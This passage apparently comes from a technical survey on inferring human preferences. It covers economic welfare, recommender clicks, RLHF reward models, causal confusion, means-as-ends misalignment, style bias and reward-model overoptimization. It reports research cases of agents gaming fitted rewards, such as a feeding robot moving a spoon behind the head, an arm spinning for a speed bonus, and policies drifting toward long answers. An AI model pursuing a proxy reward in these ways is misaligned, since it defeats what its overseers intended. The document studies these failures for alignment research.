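In a third experiment, the walker ate donuts twice and took the long route to the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 people agreed. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 54 percent from an even split, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. The result does suggest that people don't simply count visits. But all these comparisons test whether the model's assumptions about error match people's, and Evans and colleagues call for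 a better standard than human judgment.

### Welfare when some choices are mistakes

Economists need to separate errors from preferences to judge whether a policy makes people better off. In 2007 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices can reveal mistakes if the analyst assumes something about preferences. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads several times, and a gambler now prefers a bet that pays 9 dollars on tails to one that pays 10 dollars on heads. If money is worth the same to the gambler however the coin lands, the gambler must think tails is more likely. The analyst knows the coin is fair and can conclude that the bet on heads would have been better for the gambler. The argument fails if the gambler enjoys betting on tails.

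B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose someone orders salad when choosing lunch in the morning but fries when hungry at the counter, and always picks either over skipping lunch. By this rule, both meals are better than skipping lunch, but neither is better than the other. An analyst may exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel's example is an American in London who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car. Excluding the choice of fries would rank salad first, but the analyst would first have to judge whether hunger distorts the person's preference or is part of it.

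Policymakers also have to judge whether people's choices reflect their preferences or are mistakes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that leaving people alone respects their choices but does little about their mistakes, while nudging them requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They hope that AI systems can help people work out for themselves what they would want on reflection.

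### Clicks and preferences

Companies that recommend posts, videos and products have far more data than these economists, but it is mostly about what people click. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what to order from what its owner eats. It reliably reorders milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos and used to limit how many they ate by keeping only small bags in the house. Because the small bags run out quickly, the pantry orders larger ones. The owner grows less happy with the pantry even as it gets better at predicting what they will eat.

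They call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backward from behavior to a state of mind, which a designer who only wants people to click doesn't need to do. They define preferences as what people would choose with more deliberation.

A 2022 audit found that Facebook's Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower for American users, even after accounting for how interesting users found the content. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure appeared to increase the bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that the algorithm had learned from fast, automatic clicks.

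More data on clicks would not correct this, but data on other behavior might. Reading an article to the end or commenting on it takes more thought than clicking. Suppose researchers score each behavior from 0 (fully deliberate) to 1 (fully automatic). Clicks score 0.9 and comments score 0.6, and the user favors friends of their own race by 12 points when clicking and 8 points when commenting. A straight line through these two results reaches zero at fully deliberate choice, so the user would have no preference for their own race. If the curve flattens below 0.6, the user might still favor their own race by 8 points. The data include no behavior scored below 0.6, so the answer depends on a theory of how automatic behavior works.

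Surveys can supply some of the missing observations. A company can ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and use that relationship to estimate what similar users want. Even a partial correction can help. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on search results partly because those results are near the top, and search engines improved when their designers corrected for this.

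The same problem arises when a machine learns from experts. A system trained on radiologists' diagnoses predicts what a radiologist would write, including when tired. Some studies suggest that radiologists' errors are as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift. According to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the training data typically omit how long the radiologist had been working.

### Tennis serves

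If an observer knows what someone wants, behavior can reveal what that person believes. In the poker example, an observer who knows that Alice values a win at 1 can infer from the number 0.6 that she puts her chances of winning at 80 percent.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to professional players, who presumably want to win. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. In equilibrium, all three must give the same chance of winning, or the server would gain by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues found that the chance differed widely between directions for most of the leading players they studied. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent if Djokovic did not adapt.

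To explain the errors, they assumed that servers care only about winning and estimated what each server must believe about the success of each serve. Describing one server's choices and their results without any restrictions would take 4,536 numbers, far too many to estimate from the data, so they assumed that these numbers vary in a regular way with the score and recent serves. They then compared models in which the server thinks only about the current serve, about the current point, or about the whole game. The model with a server who thinks about the current point usually fitted best. On this account, the players choose almost perfectly given their beliefs, and the errors come from those beliefs being wrong.

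Even when the reward is known, we still need a model of planning. A server who thinks about the whole game would need different beliefs to make the same choices as one with a shorter horizon, and in these data the estimates of those beliefs were too pessimistic. Tests nearly always rejected the whole-game model, which is some evidence for the shorter horizon.

It is also uncertain how wrong the players are. Earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, found roughly equal success in each direction. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference between those results and their own to "muscle memory", the effect of a player's last two first serves on the next one. They rejected equal chances of winning a single point for nine of ten pairs of players when their model included muscle memory, but for only two when it didn't. Yet for most pairs they found no significant effect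 of muscle memory on the results of serves, as opposed to their direction. They suggest that receivers may anticipate the effect and cancel it out.

### How wrong a behavioral model can be

No behavioral model will ever describe people exactly, so it matters how much error an inference can survive. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for the standard models. Let $f$ be the assumed behavioral model and $f^*$ the true one, with $g(R)$ again standing for what an application needs. The observer sees the behavior $f^*(R)$ and reports a reward $\hat R$ that would produce it under $f$. The mistake is harmless if

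$$f(\hat R) = f^*(R) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(\hat R) = g(R).$$

When the assumed model is correct, this becomes the earlier condition for tolerating ambiguity.

A wrong model of a person's mistakes can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 90 percent of the time, however much better it is, and the analyst assumes softmax. The analyst will always infer that the options' values differ by $\log 9$, or about 2.2 units. This is enough to choose between the two options on the person's behalf, but not to decide whether the better one is worth giving up something else to get.

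Other errors are small but do great damage. Suppose a course takes effort now and brings one unit of benefit at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the benefits are worth 99 units. If a person enrolls with probability 0.73, softmax implies that enrolling is worth one unit more than not enrolling, so the effort has a disutility of 98. An analyst who knows the benefit but assumes a discount factor of 0.98 values the benefits at 49 and infers a disutility of 48. Both models give the correct enrollment probability. If a tutor then offers the same benefits for a known disutility of 60, the person would gain 39 units by accepting, but an assistant that relies on the analyst's model would calculate a loss of 11 and decline.

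Most methods for inferring rewards from behavior assume a constant discount factor, but behavioral research favors hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate find that very mild misspecification of the behavioral model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite 2021 experiments in which wrong behavioral models produced large errors that shrank as the models became more accurate. In a 2020 study they cite, wrong assumptions about which options a person had were sometimes catastrophic.

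Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to prevent this. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about what people want, but warns in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) that a system will still reach badly wrong conclusions if its feedback is systematically biased. For example, an assistant that considers every possible cost for the course but is certain of the discount factor will become more confident that the cost is 48 as it watches more people enroll.

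## Reward models fitted to human comparisons

Developers of language models usually ask people to judge responses instead of inferring a reward from what people do. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices and train the language model on the reward model's scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

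The usual statistical model comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, it gives the probability that an annotator picks $y$ as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is softmax with two options. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

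where the sum runs over all comparisons and $y^+$ is the response the annotator picked. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the picked response is two units ahead and 2.13 if it is two units behind.

### What the comparisons identify

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B. The loss is smallest when $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.6, so the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The two scores could be 0.41 and 0, or 100.41 and 100. More generally, adding any number $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes none of the predictions:

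$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x).$$

A score of 5 for a recipe and 3 for a poem therefore doesn't mean that the recipe was better. Training a language model doesn't require comparing scores across prompts, because the language model only has to choose among responses to the prompt it receives. But a developer can't use such comparisons to find the prompts that the language model handles worst.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that the data identify differences only where comparisons cover them. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the gap between B and C could be anything. Comparing B with C would identify that gap, and the Bradley-Terry formula would then imply the gap between A and D as well. The assumed noise again sets the unit of reward, and with normal noise the 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.25 standard deviations.

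In practice, a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared. It uses the same parameters for every response, so it can misrank even responses that people have compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order to every annotator. This happens because misranking that pair lets the model better fit other pairs that affect the loss more.

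### Disagreement read as noise

The gap of 0.41 fits very different groups of annotators. Every annotator might be unsure and pick A six times in ten, or 60 percent might be certain that A is better and 40 percent certain that B is. If each annotator judges the pair once, both groups produce the same data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula can hold even when no annotator wavers, provided that their personal biases follow a particular distribution. The formula may therefore be treating disagreement between annotators as noise.

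Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one unit of utility by seeing the information and the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Showing it would raise average utility by 3.2, but the fitted reward scores it 1.39 below the alternative. If the poorer students gained only one unit, showing it would lower average utility by 0.6, but the comparisons would be the same.

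Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from human comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### What the fitted score averages

When the loss is minimized, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, so the reward model gives higher scores to responses with higher win rates. Ranking responses by average win rate is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and annotators compare each pair equally often. B then gets the highest score, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B.

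| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer A to B. This may be a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks B first or second and 40 percent rank A last. But without C in the comparisons, A would score 0.41 above B, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other responses the developers include. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies can affect the scores. One remedy gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

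The fitted scores in the table also predict that 58 percent of annotators will pick B over A, when only 40 percent do. A developer could detect this error by checking the predictions pair by pair. But many developers discard the evidence by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which makes a 60/40 split look unanimous. Keeping every label may not be enough. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models, even when trained on all the individual labels, produced similar score gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed on a pair.

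Several judgments from the same person can separate doubt from disagreement. If annotators judged the same pair twice without remembering their first answer, unsure annotators would repeat it 52 percent of the time and certain ones always would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that requires rankings of three or more responses. Response times may also help, because they can indicate how strong a preference is.

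Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a range of possible utilities to each response. They tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the response itself explained 89 percent of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data. When they combined the two without recording whether each annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness, the figure fell to 53 percent, showing that relevant information was missing.

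They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. Another version of their method did so for 32 percent when it used average utility, but for 13 percent when it used a very pessimistic estimate. It judged helpfulness with 66 percent accuracy either way, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

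This method relies on the identifying assumption that the utilities of two responses vary independently. A wide range also doesn't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

### Accurate rewards, failed robots

A reward model can go wrong even if all the annotators agree. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of rewards that predict comparisons well but produce bad behavior when optimized. The study used three simulated tasks: a robot arm touches a target (Reacher), a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

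Each task had a known true reward, so Tien and colleagues could generate comparisons without human error. They trained an expert robot, made it act at random between 0 and 100 percent of the time, and recorded 324 attempts. They paired every attempt with every other and used the true reward to label the resulting 52,326 pairs. They then fitted a neural network to these labels, trained a new robot on the fitted reward, and measured how often it succeeded.

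| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the fitted reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Fitted reward earned by the robot trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Fitted reward earned by the robot trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

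For the feeding robot, let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative numbers for positions behind it. The true reward decreases as the distance $|d|$ increases, but the fitted reward decreased as $d$ increased. The two agree as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth, as it did in most of the recorded attempts. At 30 centimeters behind the mouth, the true reward is the same as at 30 centimeters in front, but the fitted reward is higher than at the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

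In Reacher, recorded attempts with faster arm movement had scored slightly higher, so the fitted reward gave a small bonus for speed. The robot folded its arm and spun so fast that the bonus outweighed everything else.

Tien and colleagues checked whether ordinary training failures could explain these results. The reward models were about as accurate on new comparisons as on the training data, so they had not merely memorized the examples. Robots trained on the true reward did well, so the tasks were learnable. The strongest evidence is in the last two rows of the table, where the failing robots earned more of the fitted reward than the successful ones did. Training had therefore optimized the fitted reward well, and the problem was the fitted reward itself.

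The effect of more data depended on the task. The feeding robot succeeded 6 percent of the time with 780 comparisons and 60 percent with 52,326, while the itch-scratching robot's success rate stayed near zero throughout. The recorded attempts included some positions on the far side of the mouth, so unlimited data of the same kind might have identified the feeding reward, but with realistic amounts these rare cases had little effect on the fit. In a fourth task, a simulated cheetah runs and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. The fitted reward for this task was roughly right with the larger datasets.

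Validation accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing a reward model. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the labels, some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5 percent. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in Reacher but not in the feeding task, where the reward model misused the spoon's position, which is relevant. Leaving out relevant inputs did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97 to 4 percent when the reward model received no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

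Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons from the robot's own attempts during training, but this did not solve the problem. Choosing comparisons more carefully may work better. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with misleading clues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves, so calm water usually means the agent has stopped at the goal. A reward model may then learn to reward calm water anywhere. Their method selects for comparison the attempts whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty. In a grid with lava, it raised the average true reward from 8.7 to 17.7. They ran each method only five times, so the statistical evidence is modest, and their method may be sensitive to labeling errors.

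### Means and ends

People may judge a situation by what it leads to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste or may only want to stay healthy. If she only wants to stay healthy, an assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook her more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this mistake can have very bad results.

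The three states in their example are a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal, with rewards of 0, $-1$ and $M$ respectively. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. There it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state. If $\epsilon = 1/8$ and $M = 21$, a full round lasts ten steps on average and earns $21 - 1 = 20$, or 2 per step.

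| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16 |
| Terminal goal | 21 | 19 |

The value column shows how much more reward an agent that acts well can expect if it starts in that state rather than in the common state. The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself but valuable because the terminal goal is one step away.

Now suppose annotators compare pairs of steps from the same starting state and prefer the step that ends in the more valuable state. The standard method assumes they are comparing the states' rewards instead. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method then returns the value column as the reward, up to a constant, as long as the comparisons link all the states. This fitted reward predicts the annotators' choices perfectly. But an agent that optimizes it earns 16 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and only $(16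 + 19)/10 = 3.5$ by making rounds. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is $-1$ per step, the worst possible average.

Their Theorem 3 shows that this happens for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 if

$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1/8$, any $M$ above 1.16 is enough. When annotators compare longer clips, the fitted reward becomes some blend of reward and value. If the blend is a weighted average, the agent in the example gets stuck once the weight on value exceeds about 19 percent. If the terminal goal is worth 201 and the agent takes 98 steps on average to leave the common state, a weight of 1.6 percent is enough to get it stuck.

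Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this problem. It adds reward when the agent moves to a more valuable state and subtracts reward when the agent moves back, so the agent gains nothing by standing still, whereas the fitted reward is given again at every step.

The harm arises only if the best state is hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a valuable but unrewarding state. Marklund and colleagues expect many real environments to have both features, but they doubt that real fitted rewards will be exact weighted averages of reward and value.

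### Separating quality from style

If the language model responses that annotators prefer tend to be long, neatly formatted or flattering, a reward model may learn to reward those features for their own sake. Higher scores for long responses are not enough to show that this has happened, because long responses may also be better.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures a feature's effect on the reward model's score by having a language model rewrite each response. Suppose a gloomy film review with typing errors scores 2, and a cheerful rewrite scores 5. The rewrite may also have fixed the errors, in which case the difference of 3 overstates the effect of cheerfulness. *RATE* therefore has the language model rewrite the cheerful version back into a gloomy one. If that version, now without errors, scores 4, the effect of cheerfulness is 5 − 4 = 1. This works if the unwanted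 changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score whatever the tone.

Other researchers try to train reward models to ignore unwanted features. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a language model to identify the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and to write versions of the answer that are better or worse in just one of them. They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the comparison a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, the reward model should learn to ignore other differences between them.

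On RewardBench, a standard test of how often a model picks the better response, their best model was 87.8 percent accurate, compared with 82.5 percent for an earlier debiasing method and 81.2 percent for ordinary training. The improvement came mostly from questions about safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, their method did slightly worse than the earlier one in five of six comparisons. Rewording the test items without changing their meaning still lowered the new method's accuracy by about 20 percent, compared with 22 percent for the earlier method.

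They also prove that their approach can recover the true reward if the rewrites are perfect and the true reward depends only on the listed qualities. The list is therefore an identifying assumption. If annotators really value brevity but the language model leaves it off the list, training will teach the reward model to ignore it.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for length, paragraph breaks, words copied from the question, exclamation marks and bold text when the reward model scores a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that should affect the score and a part that should not. On mathematics problems, this model's average score hardly changed with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03), while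 other reward models tended to penalize long answers. A score that doesn't change with length is the right result only if longer solutions are no better or worse on average.

Removing one unwanted feature can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long responses. Its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions incorrectly more often. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

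Developers usually test such corrections on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this kind of test can give identical results for a correction that succeeds, one that shifts the problem to another feature, and one that goes too far, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. None of the 30 published works they examined on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two language models, or to select among their responses, and then checking the responses for changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

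## Optimizing a fitted reward model

Training against a reward model is a search for the responses with the highest scores, and some of the highest scores are mistakes.

Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 500 words and preferred the longer ones. One reward model adds a point for every 100 words but stops at 500 words, while another keeps adding points. Both fit the comparisons equally well, but the first gives a 5,000-word answer 5 points and the second gives it 50. A language model trained on the second will learn to write very long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern in which strong optimization moves a policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

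Errors also matter where data are plentiful. Suppose the fitted score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the true reward's variance. A response that scores 5 points above average is then only 4 points better on average, because selecting for high scores also selects responses whose noise happens to be positive. This is fairly harmless, since a higher score still means a better response on average. The error about length is worse because it can make responses deteriorate as their scores rise.

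### How far training has moved a policy

Researchers usually measure the change in a policy by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. For one prompt $x$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

If a language model originally gives each of two answers half the time, and training raises the share of one to 90 percent, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. If training raises it to 100 percent, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

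A developer can also optimize without any training, by generating $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the divergence of this best-of-$n$ selection is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

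The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the reward first grows in proportion to $d$, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

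Larger proxies and more comparisons gave a higher gold reward. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ selection to achieve the same gain, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid overoptimization.

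Developers would like to stop optimizing at the peak. Gao and colleagues could predict its height for proxies of different sizes, but only because they had a gold reward to measure. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that no one can locate the peak in advance for a general-purpose AI system, because no one can describe mathematically how its training objective differs from what its developers want. They conclude that optimization of such systems must be limited. Developers can still look for the peak during training by collecting new human judgments, but this works only for qualities that people can judge.

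### A ceiling set by the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without any information about their rewards. The optimized policy can use $M$ comparisons but must stay within an average divergence of $K$. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies

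$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain once by the divergence and once by the data. For the divergence, a standard inequality from information theory implies that for any positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the square root in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

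In the data half of the proof, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Choosing a response that appears in none of them gains nothing on average, because the comparisons contain no information about it. On average, at most $2pM$ of the responses that appear suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts where no compared response is both suitable and better than average. Neither half of the proof depends on how the reward model is fitted, so under these assumptions no fitting method can beat the bound.

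Suppose $p$ is 0.01. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is $\log 6{,}001$, or 8.7, and the data limit the gain to about $4.2\sigma$. With 3 million comparisons, the logarithm is 11.0 and the limit is about $4.7\sigma$, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only an eighth. Once the divergence from the starting policy reaches the logarithm, 8.7 in the first case and 11.0 in the second, moving further can't raise the limit. But to apply this rule, a developer has to estimate $p$, a stylized measure of how much different prompts have in common.

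Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the bound when the data and the divergence are both very large. It compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. The gap is wider at ordinary sizes. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, the set covers about 775 responses. About eight of those suit a given prompt, and the best of eight is only about $1.4\sigma$ above the mean, so the ceiling of $4.2\sigma$ may be far above what anyone could achieve.

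To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. For 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 responses each, selected the best of $N$ by the proxy's score, and recorded the highest gold reward that any $N$ achieved. They then fitted the curve

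$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

It explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for a straight line in $M$. The results were similar when they reweighted the responses by score instead of selecting one. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, the variation explained fell to about 95 or 96 percent.

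These results are strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root did significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels. Because $a$ and $b$ are free parameters, the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. The gold scores were not normally distributed, which suggests that the shape holds beyond the idealized model. Aouad and colleagues did not test human judgments or trained policies.

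The bound also does not explain why true reward falls. When $K$ exceeds the limit set by the data, the ceiling stays flat. A policy falls below the ceiling if the proxy incorrectly scores the responses that optimization finds, as in the length example.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Training a language model with every available reward model would take a lot of compute, so developers usually choose among them by accuracy, the share of comparisons each one gets right. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

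Suppose a language model gives responses A and B equally often, and A is better. Training changes the log-odds of A against B, and the expected score increases with the log-odds at the rate

$$\pi(A)\,\pi(B)\,(r_A - r_B) = 0.25\,(r_A - r_B).$$

A reward model that scores the responses 1 and −1 gives a rate of 0.5. One that scores them 0.501 and 0.499 is just as accurate but gives a rate of 0.0005. Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't always solve this, because a reward model can give widely different scores to responses that the language model almost never gives and still give the common ones nearly equal scores.

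Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version. Let $v$ be the variance of the scores of the language model's own responses, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$v^{-1/3},$$

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. For a simplified policy in which every response has its own parameter, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher score than everything else and ranks the rest wrongly.

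In their main experiment, the "true" reward came from an existing reward model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of responses from the language model and an existing dataset. They also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. The table shows three of the five proxies, along with the compressed reward and the true reward.

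| Reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

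They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward. The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first two passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

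The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it comes from only a few reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow to optimize. Razin and colleagues also found that accuracy matters more in longer training. The true reward levels off sooner when training uses a proxy, and may then fall. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$ selection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

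Some reward model errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple policy in which the log-weight of each response grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.62, so the best response's log-weight grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$ and the mediocre one's at $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$. The mediocre response soon crowds out the others, and training can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, only the best response gains weight.

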